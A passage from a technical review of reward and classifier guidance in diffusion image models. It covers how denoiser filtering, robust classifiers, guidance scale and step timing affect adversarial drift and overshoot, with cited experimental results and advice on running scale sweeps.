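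Some methods skip the denoiser's derivative, often to save computation. MPGD, one of the methods that Shen and colleagues compared, takes the gradient with respect to the clean estimate and applies it directly, so a push toward meaningless texture enters unfiltered. A variant called MPGD-Z adds an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to keep the result near the manifold. Jeon and Kim name two more methods, LAGS and QGF, which replace the derivative with a finite difference or with the identity matrix. The identity matrix filters nothing, but a finite difference can preserve some of the filtering because it compares the denoiser's outputs at nearby inputs. Guidance with a noise-trained classifier doesn't use the denoiser's derivative either. The classifier takes xₜ directly, so the guidance depends entirely on the classifier's own gradient.

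Shen and colleagues' experiment on human motion shows the effect of omitting the denoiser's factor. They steered a model that generates a moving figure as a sequence of joint positions, using an objective that included the distance between a target and the figure's position in the final frame. Without the factor, the gradient of this distance is zero in every frame except the last, and MPGD without an autoencoder failed to bring the figure accurately to the target. With the factor, the gradient spreads over the whole sequence, because in real motion a person's position in one frame depends on the frames before it. The distance is a simple formula with no adversarial weakness, so the experiment shows that the factor coordinates a change across frames but does not test whether it suppresses texture.

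### How much the guiding network matters

Shen and colleagues also followed classifier gradients without a diffusion model. The gradient of a classifier trained to withstand adversarial examples gave much more vivid results than that of the noise-trained classifier, while the gradient of the off-the-shelf ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable.

That order makes sense. Noise hides faint patterns, so a classifier that has to label noisy images must rely on larger shapes, and how much it does so depends on the noise level. Adversarial training goes further, because it builds training examples from the patterns the classifier's current gradient favours and labels them with the true class. But the evidence is thin, since it covers only two classes, judged by eye. The noise-trained classifier also received a noise level that fell from step to step, as in a real sampling run, which may have helped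 it.

Kawar, Ganz and Elad tested an adversarially trained classifier in an actual sampler. They added noise to each training image, then altered it along the classifier's gradient in up to seven small steps, stopping as soon as the classifier misclassified it. They trained the classifier to give the altered image its correct label. They compared it with Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier, which has the same architecture and was also trained on noisy images, so the main difference was the adversarial training.

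On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with each classifier at its best guidance scale, FID was 2.97 with the ordinary classifier and 2.85 with the robust one, compared with 5.91 without guidance. The paper gives FID for a range of scales only on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. There the robust classifier gave a lower FID at every scale, but only by 0.03 to 0.08. At the best scale, FID was 7.58 with the robust classifier, 7.62 with the ordinary one and 7.67 without guidance. Gaps this small could come from chance differences between training runs.

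Precision and recall on ImageNet are more informative:

| Guidance scale | Ordinary classifier, precision / recall | Robust classifier, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.74 / 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.82 / 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 / 0.37 | 0.89 / 0.39 |

At equal scales, the robust classifier was at least as good on both, so it did more than trade one for the other.

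Evaluators in the human survey also preferred the robust classifier's images, though less strongly than the share of pairs won (61.5% to 31.5%) suggests. They gave 5,018 answers about 200 pairs of images, choosing the robust classifier's image in 40.4% of answers and the ordinary classifier's in 32.4%, and seeing no difference in the rest. When they had a preference, they chose the robust classifier's image about 55% of the time. The gap is wider when counted by pairs because a narrow majority is enough to win a pair. The robust classifier also used a guidance scale of 1 and the ordinary one 0.5, so some of the preference may reflect the difference in scale. Kawar, Ganz and Elad show a handful of cases in which the ordinary classifier did better, mostly on lighting, saturation and focus. Overall, adversarial training modestly improved on a classifier that was already trained on noisy images.

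The difference is much larger when the alternative is a classifier trained only on clean images. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) compared such a classifier with a noise-trained one on synthetic 64 by 64 pixel images, each showing one of four sports balls on a white background. (The paper calls the noise-trained classifier "robust", but it had no adversarial training.) Both classifiers labelled about 99% of clean images correctly. On noisy images, the clean-trained one labelled only 26.65% correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

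The team also tried two remedies: giving the classifier the clean estimate instead of the noisy image, and passing the gradients through Adam, a standard optimisation method that averages recent gradients and rescales them.

| Guidance set-up | Noise-trained classifier, FID / accuracy | Clean-trained classifier, FID / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | 26.6 / 96.9% | 126.5 / 15.6% |
| Clean estimate | 38.1 / 81.3% | 103.3 / 39.1% |
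| Noisy image, with Adam | 26.6 / 92.2% | 127.5 / 15.6% |
| Clean estimate, with Adam | 34.5 / 78.1% | 24.3 / 85.9% |

Together, the two remedies rescued the clean-trained classifier but made the noise-trained one worse.

Vaeth and colleagues traced the clean-trained classifier's failure on noisy images to instability in its guidance. They computed the cosine similarity between the guidance terms of successive steps, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It stayed high for the noise-trained classifier but close to 0 for the clean-trained one, as it would for random directions, so the clean-trained classifier's guidance terms largely cancelled out. This failure was not adversarial drift, because the target reward had not risen. The guiding classifier itself assigned only 15.6% of the finished images to the intended class.

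However, a stable gradient isn't necessarily a good one. Adam made the clean-trained classifier's gradient steadier even on noisy images, but the results did not improve. A gradient that steadily pushes toward meaningless texture would also build up more of it in the image than an erratic one. Only the large differences in the table deserve much weight, because each FID is computed from just 64 generated images and the accuracy is measured by the same classifier that guides the sampling.

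### Whether the harmful part lies along the score function

If part of the gradient leads off the manifold, removing that part should help. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, tried this with a sampler that generates an image of one ImageNet class while steering a ResNet-50 toward a deliberately wrong class. Before each shift, DPAC takes the classifier's gradient w and subtracts its component along the score function s:

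u = w − (⟨w, s⟩ / ⟨s, s⟩) · s

Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. DPAC then rescales u to length 1 and multiplies it by the guidance scale. The baseline, a reimplementation of the AdvDiff method, keeps the whole gradient. Success means the ResNet-50 assigns the wrong class.

| Guidance scale | AdvDiff, success / FID | DPAC, success / FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.1% / 35.35 | 50.1% / 35.74 |
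| 1 | 100.0% / 34.98 | 97.9% / 34.58 |
| 2 | 100.0% / 34.66 | 100.0% / 33.90 |
| 5 | 100.0% / 39.90 | 99.9% / 35.09 |
| 10 | 100.0% / 69.37 | 99.6% / 44.89 |

At scale 10, AdvDiff's images had severely corrupted colour and texture, while DPAC's kept a coherent structure. Each FID comes from only 1,300 images, but the paper also compares two versions of the inner product, which indicates how noisy the scores are. The versions differ by a constant factor that cancels in the formula, so they are effectively the same algorithm. Their FIDs at scale 10, in runs of 50 steps instead of 200, were 35.05 and 34.74. A difference of a few tenths therefore means little, but the gap between 69.37 and 44.89 is far too large to dismiss as noise.

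It is less clear that DPAC removed the off-manifold part. The score function equals (√αₜ · x̂₀ − xₜ) / σₜ², so it points from the noisy image toward a scaled copy of the clean estimate. At late steps this is roughly the direction back to the manifold, but it is only one direction, and an image can leave the manifold in many. In a version of the earlier example with three pixels that are equal in every real image, two independent directions lead off the line, and the score function at any point can account for only one of them. A gradient at right angles to the score function can still push the image along the other. If the image is at distance d from the line and moves by δ in that direction, its new distance is √(d² + δ²), which is larger than d.

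The subtraction also applies regardless of sign, so when the classifier's gradient is aligned with the score function, DPAC discards a push toward more probable images. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the exact projection in their theory is intractable and that DPAC only approximates it.

The reported energy figures further complicate the comparison. Energy here is half the sum of the squared lengths of the scaled gradients, before DPAC rescales them to length 1, and it was about 66% lower for DPAC at every scale. If those figures are right, about two thirds of the gradient's squared length lay along the score function. That would be a surprising coincidence, because the score function is a multiple of the predicted noise and only one direction among thousands. DPAC's advantage also disappears at similar energy. AdvDiff had an FID of 39.90 at an energy of 1,000, and DPAC had an FID of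 44.89 at 1,350.

The fair comparison depends on how far each method moved the image. If both rescaled their shifts to the same length, it is fair to compare them at equal guidance scales, and DPAC's advantage holds. The paper describes the injection step as identical for both methods, which suggests they did. If AdvDiff kept the raw length of its gradient, some of DPAC's advantage may come from moving the image less. In either case, the experiment is stronger evidence for changing the gradient's direction at high guidance scales than for the geometric explanation.

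### Off-the-shelf classifiers that guide well

A classifier trained only on clean images can guide diffusion sampling well. In *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024) used public ResNet checkpoints to steer Dhariwal and Nichol's class-conditional model on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. With 50,000 images per method, FID was 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with a classifier trained on noisy images, 2.36 with ResNet-50 and 2.19 with ResNet-101.

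The team reached these results by changing how the sampler uses the classifier, without retraining it. Feeding the ResNet the clean estimate instead of the noisy image lowered FID from 8.61 to 7.17 in tests with 10,000 images. (FID tends to be higher with fewer images, so these values are not comparable with the 5.91 above.) The team then replaced the ResNet's activation function, ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, with a smooth version called Softplus. This lowered FID further to 6.61.

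Ma and colleagues connect these gains to calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the images to which it gives a 70% probability belong to the class. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, an accurate estimate of a probability density also has an accurate log-gradient. Without these conditions, two functions can have nearly equal values but very different slopes. With Softplus, the calibration error fell from 0.34 to 0.07.

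Another change addresses a weakness of classifiers unrelated to hidden texture. A classifier only has to tell classes apart, so its log-probability can keep rising as an image moves away from every class. Take two equally common classes in one dimension, centred at −1 and +1, each with variance 1. The gradient of the log-probability of the class at +1 is 2/(1 + e²ˣ), which is positive everywhere, so even at x = 3, beyond the class's centre, it pushes x further out. The gradient of the joint log-probability, which also accounts for how common such an x is within the class, is 1 − x and points back toward the centre.

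Ma and colleagues move toward the joint gradient by following

f_y − log Σ exp(τ · fᵢ)

where f_y is the target class's logit and the sum runs over all classes. With τ = 1 this is the ordinary log-probability. Lowering τ to 0.5 reduced FID from 6.20 to 5.27. This choice brings back the problem in Srinivas and Fleuret's proof, because half of any function added to every logit now survives in the gradient. The lower FID suggests that, in these ResNets, the shared part of the logits did more good than harm.

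The result is more striking because the sampler takes the gradient at the clean estimate, without passing it through the denoiser, which would filter it. But the diffusion model already received the class label, so the classifier only had to improve images of the right class, not produce the class from scratch. The evidence is also mainly FID and Inception Score. Without human ratings, the old objection that guidance may improve these scores without improving the images still applies. The study shows that a classifier trained only on clean images can still be used for guidance, but it doesn't rule out some adversarial drift.

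### What to look for in a reward

Most of this evidence concerns ImageNet classifiers. Kawar, Ganz and Elad leave robust guidance with CLIP to future work, so applying these lessons to PickScore, HPSv2 or an aesthetic predictor is an extrapolation.

The most direct way to check a candidate reward is to repeat Shen and colleagues' experiment with it, following the reward's gradient from a random background for several hundred steps without a diffusion model. Recognisable shapes or colours in the result are a good sign. If the score climbs but the picture still looks like static, the reward will depend heavily on the denoiser to keep samples realistic. An aesthetic reward doesn't target a particular object, so coherent structure larger than a few pixels is a reasonable sign to look for instead.

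If two reward models are similarly accurate, the one trained on noisy or adversarially altered images is safer. It still needs checking, since GLIDE's noise-trained CLIP model produced misleading gains. In a convolutional network with ReLU, replacing the activation with Softplus is easy to try, but the reward model must still rank ordinary images correctly afterwards. The transformer networks in CLIP and BLIP already use smooth activations, so this change would help them little.

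A reward that worked in one implementation may drift in another if the sampler computes the clean estimate with gradient tracking switched off, because the gradient then doesn't pass through the denoiser, which would otherwise filter it. Generating a batch without guidance also helps, since it shows whether any images already have the desired property. If some do, the reward only has to make them more common. Otherwise, the gradient has to produce the property itself, and its flaws will matter more.

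## Setting the guidance scale

The guidance scale multiplies both the useful and the harmful parts of a reward's gradient. A scale can be too low, as Dhariwal and Nichol found when scale 1 produced unconvincing images of corgis, but drift is mostly a problem at high scales.

### Why drift grows with the scale

A higher scale strengthens the reward's push on an image but not the denoiser's pull back toward likely images. Suppose real images vary along some direction of fine texture with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the reward rises by 10 per unit in that direction. If the images are Gaussian, tilting their distribution toward the reward with guidance scale λ shifts the mean by λ × 10 × 0.01², or 0.001 · λ. This is a tenth of a standard deviation at λ = 1, which nobody would notice, but ten standard deviations at λ = 100, farther out than practically any real image. Even a perfect sampler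 of the tilted distribution would produce this shift, and a trained denoiser's errors add to it.

*Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan et al., 2024) proves a related result for samplers that add the reward's gradient directly, without passing it through the denoiser. The proof assumes that the data lie in a flat subspace and that the reward is linear, with a gradient g at right angles to that subspace. If the weight on the gradient stays above b₀, then under one noise schedule the average sample ends up more than 0.08 · b₀ · ‖g‖ from the subspace. The guaranteed error therefore grows in proportion to the weight.

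A perfect denoiser would filter out such a gradient at any scale, but real denoisers only approximate this. Guo and colleagues trained a network on 64-dimensional data from a 16-dimensional subspace and measured how far samples lay from that subspace, which is called off-support deviation. Even without guidance, the part of a sample outside the subspace was 0.039 times as long as the part inside.

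A high scale also makes each step longer, but a gradient describes the reward accurately only for small changes. For example, with the reward −(x − a)² and no diffusion model, one step of s times the gradient multiplies the distance to a by |1 − 2s|. The step halves the distance at s = 0.25, reaches a at s = 0.5, and ends farther from a than it started when s is above 1. For a neural reward, the safe step length differs from image to image and is unknown in advance.

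### Overshoot with a reward that hides nothing

Guidance can push samples too far even when the reward has no adversarial directions and the sampling steps are infinitely small. Dandapanthula and Boffi show this for Gaussian data with mean μ and variance v, using the reward −(x − a)².

As before, exact tilting leaves a variance of v/(1 + 2λv) and moves the mean a fraction 2λv/(1 + 2λv) of the way from μ to a. Practical samplers estimate the exact guidance term from a few random candidates for the finished image, often just one. With one candidate per step, the final variance is v · exp(−2λv), and the mean moves by the fraction

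√(πλv) · exp(−λv) · erfi(√(λv))

where erfi(z) is 2/√π times the integral of exp(u²) from 0 to z.

| λv | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one sample | Mean shift, exact | Mean shift, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 1.28 |

The variances are fractions of v, and the shifts are fractions of the distance from μ to a. A shift of 1 puts the mean at a, where the reward is highest, and a larger shift puts it past a. With one-sample guidance, the shift exceeds 1 once λv is above about 0.854, peaks at about 1.28 near λv = 2.3, and then falls back toward 1. The exact shift never reaches 1. At λv = 2, the one-sample results have a lower average reward than the exact ones if a is more than about 2.2 standard deviations from μ.

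The error comes mainly from the early steps. On average, the one-sample term is 1 + 2λc times its correct strength, where c is the variance of the finished values consistent with the current noisy value. At the start c equals v, so with λv = 2 the term is five times as strong as it should be. By the end c is zero and the term is correct. For this quadratic reward, the average one-sample term also equals λ times the gradient of the reward at the clean estimate, so the usual shortcut of using that gradient has the same bias.

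The samples can overshoot *a* because the clean estimate is an average, and it lies closer to μ than the value the sampler is heading toward does. A sample may already be on course to land on *a* while its clean estimate still falls short, so guidance keeps pushing it.

Dandapanthula and Boffi also analysed flow map reward guidance, which evaluates the reward at the point where the unguided sampler would finish. Its mean shift is 1 − exp(−πλ√v), which never exceeds 1, so the mean does not pass the maximum. But the sampler can still lose nearly all its variety. With λ = v = 1, it leaves only about 0.2% of the variance, while exact tilting leaves a third.

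Using more candidates per step has diminishing returns. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that k candidates can move the final distribution away from the one-sample result by at most a constant times √(log k). Going from 8 candidates to 64 raises this limit by only about 41%.

A lower scale helps more, at least in one dimension. If the goal is the exact result for λv = 1, one-sample guidance at λv ≈ 0.44 gives the right mean and leaves a variance of 0.41 instead of 0.33. But images vary by different amounts in different directions, so no single scale suits every direction. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the lower scale would move the mean less than half as far as intended. Dandapanthula and Boffi instead propose a scale that changes over the steps.

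The formulas assume a single Gaussian mode and a memoryless noise schedule, in which the sampler adds enough fresh noise to make the finished sample independent of the starting noise. Real samplers fall short of this because it requires unlimited noise at the first step. Dandapanthula and Boffi's general formula depends on ψ, the squared correlation between the starting noise and the finished value without guidance. At λv = 1, the exact mean shift is 0.67. With ψ = 0.1, one-sample guidance shifts the mean by 0.84 and leaves 0.17 of the variance, which is still too aggressive. With ψ = 0.5, it shifts the mean by only 0.45 and leaves 0.37 of the variance. A real sampler may therefore overshoot much less than the table shows, or not at all.

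One-sample guidance also packed the samples too tightly around where the reward was highest in two-dimensional tests with two modes, and in another with a two-peaked reward. The bias therefore isn't limited to a single mode or a quadratic reward.

### What happens to images as guidance gets stronger

Dandapanthula and Boffi also guided FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, at scales from 30 to 100. They rescaled each gradient to length 1, so these scales set the size of the push and are not the λ in the formulas above.

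One reward was the average blue value of the image minus the average red and green values. For a prompt about an artist by candlelight, guidance at scale 50 gave flat blue images without the artist or the candles. For a prompt about a fox, guidance at scale 100 removed the orange from its fur. Another reward was higher for images with a bright circle at the top right and a dark surround, and guidance at scale 100 brightened the circle by removing the welder. As with the brightness reward in *MIRA*, adversarial directions can't explain these failures. Overshoot might explain them, but this is uncertain because nobody knows what exact tilting of FLUX would produce, and a strong enough preference for blue might remove the candles even without overshoot. Each result also comes from only four images per setting.

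In another FLUX test, the target reward fell. The prompt described a diner with a neon sign, and the reward was a vision-language model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. The average probability was 0.781 over 20 unguided images and 0.626 over 20 images guided at scale 100. The uncertainty ranges, ±0.074 and ±0.104, overlap slightly. A push that was too strong or badly aimed is a likelier explanation than reward hacking. Dandapanthula and Boffi use the latter term, but it doesn't fit a run in which the target reward dropped. The probability was back up to 0.776 in a run with eight candidates, but that run also used half the scale, so the extra candidates may not explain the recovery.

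Two studies from 2024 used an artificial reward to test how Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older text-to-image model, responds to stronger guidance. In *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with a randomly weighted one that outputs a single number, and treated that output as the true reward. On inspection, the network seemed to score colourful natural scenes higher than dull, monochrome pictures. Using the small photographs in CIFAR-10, they then trained a second network to predict the true reward from noisy images, and used its predictions to guide sampling.

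Their guidance aims for a target value y instead of raising the reward without limit. At each step it adds

(1/σ²) · (y − m(xₜ)) · ∇m(xₜ)

where m is the predictor and 1/σ² is the guidance level. Both settings affect the strength. When the prediction is 0, a target of 16 at level 25 pushes exactly as hard as a target of 1 at level 400. The push fades as the prediction approaches the target, which plain reward guidance has no equivalent of.

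Li and colleagues tried levels of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 with targets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and generated 100 images for each combination. At every level, a higher target raised the predicted reward but widened the gap between the predicted and the true reward. In a separate test, they held the level at 100 and fixed all the randomness so the layout of each image stayed similar. As the target rose from 2 to 10, the images became more colourful and lost quality.

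Guo and colleagues used the same kind of artificial reward, with targets of 2, 4 and 10 and a batch of 20 images. Their method generates a batch, recomputes the reward's gradient from the results, and generates again. Higher targets led to higher final rewards. As the reward rose over the rounds, the images changed from photographs with detailed backgrounds to abstract, stylised pictures. This may be because the random reward is biased towards stylised pictures, and not because of adversarial drift, since a stylised picture can be coherent. Neither study asked people to rate the images.

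Neither study measured off-support deviation on Stable Diffusion, where the image manifold has no known formula. Li and colleagues measured it on synthetic 64-dimensional data with a known subspace. At low targets, the average true reward rose almost in line with the target. At higher targets it began to fall, while off-support deviation and the difference from the training distribution grew. Some decline followed from the definition of the true reward, which included a penalty for leaving the subspace. The model in this experiment also received the target as an input and used no reward gradient. The turning point therefore shows the effect of requesting values beyond the training data, which can also happen with gradient guidance.

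For image classifiers, the right scale depends on the network and the requested class. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) generates images of one class that a classifier assigns to another, and sets the scale separately for each classifier. If an attempt fails, the algorithm increases both the scale and the share of the wrong class in the text guidance, then tries again. With ViT-H, a large image classifier, randomly chosen wrong classes led to visible artifacts and an FID of 88.0 against real ImageNet photographs, compared with 53.9 when the wrong class was similar to the true one. Both versions fooled ViT-H in more than 98% of cases, so the success rate did not reflect the difference in image quality.

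### Telling overshoot from adversarial directions

Overshoot and adversarial directions both get worse as the scale rises, and both can occur in the same image, but they produce errors in different directions. For a quadratic reward, overshoot appears in directions where images vary a lot, such as overall brightness or colour. In directions where images vary little, one-sample guidance and exact tilting nearly agree, because both shifts are close to 2λv when λv is small. Adversarial directions instead lead toward textures that real images hardly contain.

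| Observation | Suggests overshoot | Suggests adversarial directions |
|---|---|---|
| Target reward at high scales | levels off or falls | keeps rising while the images get worse |
| Visible change | exaggerated colour, brightness or composition | fine texture, or almost nothing |
| Images from different seeds | grow alike | may stay as varied as before |
| A separate network trained for the same purpose | registers much of the change | registers little of it |
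| A simple formula, such as average blueness, as the reward | the failure can still occur | the failure disappears |

The first row is useful only when the reward has a peak that samples can overshoot. A classifier's log-probability may have no such peak, so guidance can exaggerate a class while the target reward keeps rising. Increasing similarity between samples from different seeds isn't decisive either, because exact tilting also reduces variety, though by less.

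Checking results with a separate network is most informative for classifiers. Collins and colleagues tested plain classifier guidance, using the gradient of a ResNet-50 to steer images toward a randomly chosen wrong class. The ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6% of the results, but eight other classifiers misclassified only 26% to 35%. Some of those errors must be ordinary mistakes on generated images, so guidance probably caused even fewer. If guidance had only exaggerated real features of the wrong class, the other classifiers should have recognised them too, so most of the effect must have come from patterns specific to the ResNet-50.

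The damaged images made for ViT-H fooled the eight other classifiers 66% to 74% of the time, and Collins and colleagues attribute part of that success to the artifacts. A badly damaged image is hard for any classifier to label, so a high error rate in other classifiers doesn't show that they chose the intended class. How often a second classifier chooses that class is a better measure to record than how often it is wrong.

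The widening gap between the predictor's score and the true reward in Li and colleagues' experiment also suggests that overshoot alone doesn't explain the result. An image that merely had too much colour should have scored high on both. But the predictor was trained on tiny photographs, so some of the gap may be ordinary error on unfamiliar images.

### Running a scale sweep

Published guidance scales don't transfer between implementations because some samplers rescale the gradient to length 1, others keep its raw length, and rewards differ in their units. If a sampler adds the gradient times the guidance scale at every denoising step, doubling the number of steps also roughly doubles the total guidance added. A sweep of this scale should therefore keep the sampler, the number of steps and the classifier-free guidance scale fixed.

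A starting value can be chosen by logging the ratio of the guidance shift's length to the length of the denoiser's own change at each step. A scale at which this ratio is typically about 0.1 is a reasonable lowest nonzero setting, although that figure is a rule of thumb. Doubling that scale five times and adding a run at zero gives seven settings, with the nonzero ones covering a 32-fold range. The highest should visibly damage some images. If it doesn't, the range needs to be extended for the sweep to show where the damage begins.

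Every scale should use the same prompts and starting noise, so that each guided image has an unguided counterpart. A workable size is 25 prompts with four seeds each, or 100 images per scale. Some prompts should conflict with the reward's likely biases, as a night scene would if the reward favours bright pictures. Several seeds per prompt are needed to see whether the images are becoming more alike.

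With 100 pairs, the standard error of a preference rate near 50% is about 5 percentage points, so the sweep can detect a 60% preference but not a 55% one. Detecting a 55% preference would take about 400 pairs. Images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the real uncertainty somewhat larger. Dandapanthula and Boffi report 11 to 23 seconds per guided image for FLUX on one GPU, so the 700 images would take about 2 to 4.5 hours.

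A plot of the target reward against the scale should show a thin line for each seed as well as the average, because a steady average can hide a few collapsed images. Plots below it should show how often people prefer the guided image to its unguided counterpart, and how much the four images for each prompt differ. In GLIDE, human evaluators also chose the scale for each guidance method before the methods were compared. If human ratings are too expensive for every setting, they can be collected at zero and at the three or four scales around the point where the images start to change character.

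Plotting human preference against the target reward also helps when comparing two guidance methods. Comparing them at the same scale can be misleading, because one may guide samples less strongly at that scale. Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison on artificial data and found that, at the same reward, samples guided through the denoiser stayed closer to the data than samples that followed the raw gradient.

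The search for a scale ends when human preference has fallen at two successive settings, even if the target reward is still climbing. Reaching a preset reward is a poor stopping rule, because adversarial patterns can also produce that reward. The best choice is the lowest scale whose preference rate is indistinguishable from the highest one. That scale needs one more test on new prompts and seeds, since the best of seven noisy results tends to look better than it is. If people prefer the unguided images at every setting, or if the damage begins before the desired property appears, no value of the scale will fix the problem.

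## Choosing which denoising steps to guide

A sampler can weaken or omit the reward's gradient at some denoising steps. Some researchers do this at early steps, when the estimate of the clean image is still blurry. Others stop applying the gradient before the last steps, when the composition has settled and the gradient can change little besides texture. These precautions address different errors, and one schedule can include both.

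### Why late steps are the most exposed

A diffusion sampler settles the layout of an image early and its fine texture late. Adversarial patterns often consist of fine texture, which the denoiser tends to remove if enough noise levels remain. A Gaussian model shows how quickly this protection fades. Suppose that the sampler is deterministic and that guidance shifts the noisy image along a direction in which real images have variance v. The finished image keeps the shift multiplied by

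√( v / (αₜ · v + σₜ²) )

This factor is 1 at every noise level along a coarse direction with a standard deviation of 1, so a change of composition survives no matter when the sampler makes it. Along a texture direction with a standard deviation of 0.01, the factor is 0.01 at the start of the run and 0.71 when σₜ has fallen to 0.01, so the denoiser erases 99% of a texture pattern added at the first step but only 29% of one added near the end. The denoiser also filters the gradient less as the run proceeds.

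Rewards trained on noisy images may also lose some of their protection against adversarial drift as the noise decreases. Shen and colleagues prove that if a loss stays between −C and C, its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has a Lipschitz constant (a limit on its steepness anywhere) of at most C · √(2/(πσ²)). Averaging spreads a sudden jump in the loss over a distance of about σ, so less noise allows a steeper slope. A loss that jumps from −C to C reaches the bound exactly.

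| Noise level σ | Steepest possible slope of the averaged loss, for C = 1 | Share of a texture shift that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 80 | 71% |

The slopes in the table are upper bounds, so a real network may stay far below 80 at low noise. The theorem also requires a bounded loss, but a classifier's negative log-probability can grow without limit. A noise-trained classifier learns its own response to noisy images, so it isn't literally the average of a clean classifier's outputs. The bound explains how noise training could help less at late steps, but gives no estimate of how much less.

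Shen and colleagues also bound how fast the gradient can change, giving the limit as 2C/σ. The jump from −C to C exceeds this limit when σ is below about 0.24, because its smoothed gradient changes at a rate of up to 0.48 · C/σ². This maximum rate grows faster than 1/σ as the noise falls, so a shift short enough at an early step may be too long at a late one.

Noise does not smooth an off-the-shelf reward at any step, because the reward's input is the clean estimate, to which the sampler adds no noise. With such a reward, guiding late steps is riskier than guiding early ones because the denoiser filters less of the gradient and has less chance to remove what guidance has added.

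### The loss over a run

Shen and colleagues also explain why the loss in their ResNet-50 runs oscillated during the early denoising steps and fell quickly during the late ones. Early steps change the image a lot, so they can undo the improvement from the latest gradient update. Late steps change the image less, so the improvements accumulate.

For example, suppose each gradient step cuts the loss by 10% and the next denoising step raises it by at most 5%. Each pair of steps then multiplies the loss by at most 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, so after 50 pairs the loss is at most about 6% of its starting value. If denoising can raise the loss by 20%, this factor can reach 1.08, and the loss may grow despite the guidance.

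Shen and colleagues turn this into a theorem, but its guarantee is weak for images. The guaranteed decrease is proportional to the square of the variance of the finished images compatible with xₜ, measured in the direction where they vary least. If realistic images form a thin region of pixel space, that variance is close to zero, and so is the guaranteed decrease. The recorded curves are better evidence than the proof, although they come from only a couple of runs.

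A late fall in the loss can occur with or without drift. The clean estimate also sharpens at late steps, so the classifier may be responding to a bird that was already taking shape. But the failed "indigo bird" run reached a low loss too. Comparing the loss curve with one from an unguided run that starts from the same noise helps, because only the gap between the two comes from guidance. If most of the gap opens after the composition has stopped changing, guidance has lowered the loss mainly by changing detail. The curves don't show whether that detail is real plumage or meaningless texture.

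### What the gradient changes in the picture

In *Inference-Time Search Using Side Information for Diffusion-Based Image Reconstruction*, Farahbakhsh, Kunde and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to restore damaged photographs of faces, with a second photograph of the same person as a reference. The reward came from AdaFace, a face recognition network, and measured how closely the restored face matched the reference. They ran four random seeds at four gradient scales each, and fixed all the noise within a seed so that only the scale changed. The gradient altered wrinkles and facial lines but did not change the structure of the face, which depended mainly on the initial noise.

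This fits the idea that reward gradients act mostly on detail, but the experiment didn't compare early guidance with late guidance. The damaged photograph also limited how much the structure could change, since the restored face had to match it. In text-to-image generation, a reward can change the layout more.

The gradient did bring the restored faces closer to the right identity by AdaFace's measure. For photographs with a missing rectangle, the average distance to the true face fell from 0.739 to 0.475. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that this isn't reward hacking, because the sampler is never given the true photograph. However, AdaFace supplied both the reward and the measurement. A pattern that makes AdaFace wrongly match a face to one photograph of a person may well make it match that face to another photograph of the same person, so some of the improvement could still be adversarial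 drift.

The number of steps also seemed to matter. With 1,000 steps, a scale of about 0.5 improved the identity match without visible artifacts. Samplers with 200 or 100 steps were more sensitive, and larger scales quickly damaged their images. Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest that a longer run gives the diffusion model more chances to steer away from adversarial solutions. That is plausible, but the sampling method also changed. The 100-step sampler was MPGD, which normally skips the denoiser's derivative, and the lack of that filter may explain part of its sensitivity.

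*Active Learning Inspired ControlNet Guidance for Augmenting Semantic Segmentation Datasets* (2025) comes closer to testing timing. It steers an image generator to produce training pictures for segmentation networks, and compares guidance weights that favour early steps with weights that favour late ones. Early-weighted guidance changed the structure of objects, while late-weighted guidance mainly changed their texture. Early-weighted guidance could also be stronger overall before the changes looked unnatural. The paper prints the early weight as αₜ, which by the usual definition is largest at late steps, but the reported effects fit the labels, so the formula probably uses a different convention. Both versions applied guidance throughout the run and differed in total strength, so the result supports the general pattern but does not identify a safe cut-off.

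Early guidance can still cause drift, because a reward can also score meaningless coarse shapes highly, and the Gaussian model predicts that a coarse change made early will persist in full. Guiding early should reduce meaningless grain more reliably than misshapen objects.

### The case for holding back at early steps

Early estimates of the clean image are blurry, and few reward models are trained on images that blurry. The gradient at early steps may therefore reflect a reward model's response to blur more than to the subject. For example, ImageReward became a reliable guide to the finished image only in the last quarter of Xu and colleagues' runs.

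Familiarity with blurred images would not solve the whole problem, because one clean estimate still stands for many possible finished images. Dandapanthula and Boffi trace the overshoot in their Gaussian example to this uncertainty, and derive a correction. For Gaussian images and the reward −(x − a)², exact guidance follows the gradient of

−λ · (m − a)² / (1 + 2λvₜ)

where m is the clean estimate and vₜ is the variance of the finished images compatible with the current noisy one. The usual shortcut omits the denominator. Dividing the reward's weight by the same quantity restores the correct strength:

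λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λvₜ)

They call this reward damping. If the images have variance v, the remaining uncertainty is vₜ = v(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²v), where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image. When v = 1, damping gives these weights:

| Progress t | Remaining uncertainty vₜ | Weight for λ = 1 | Weight for λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
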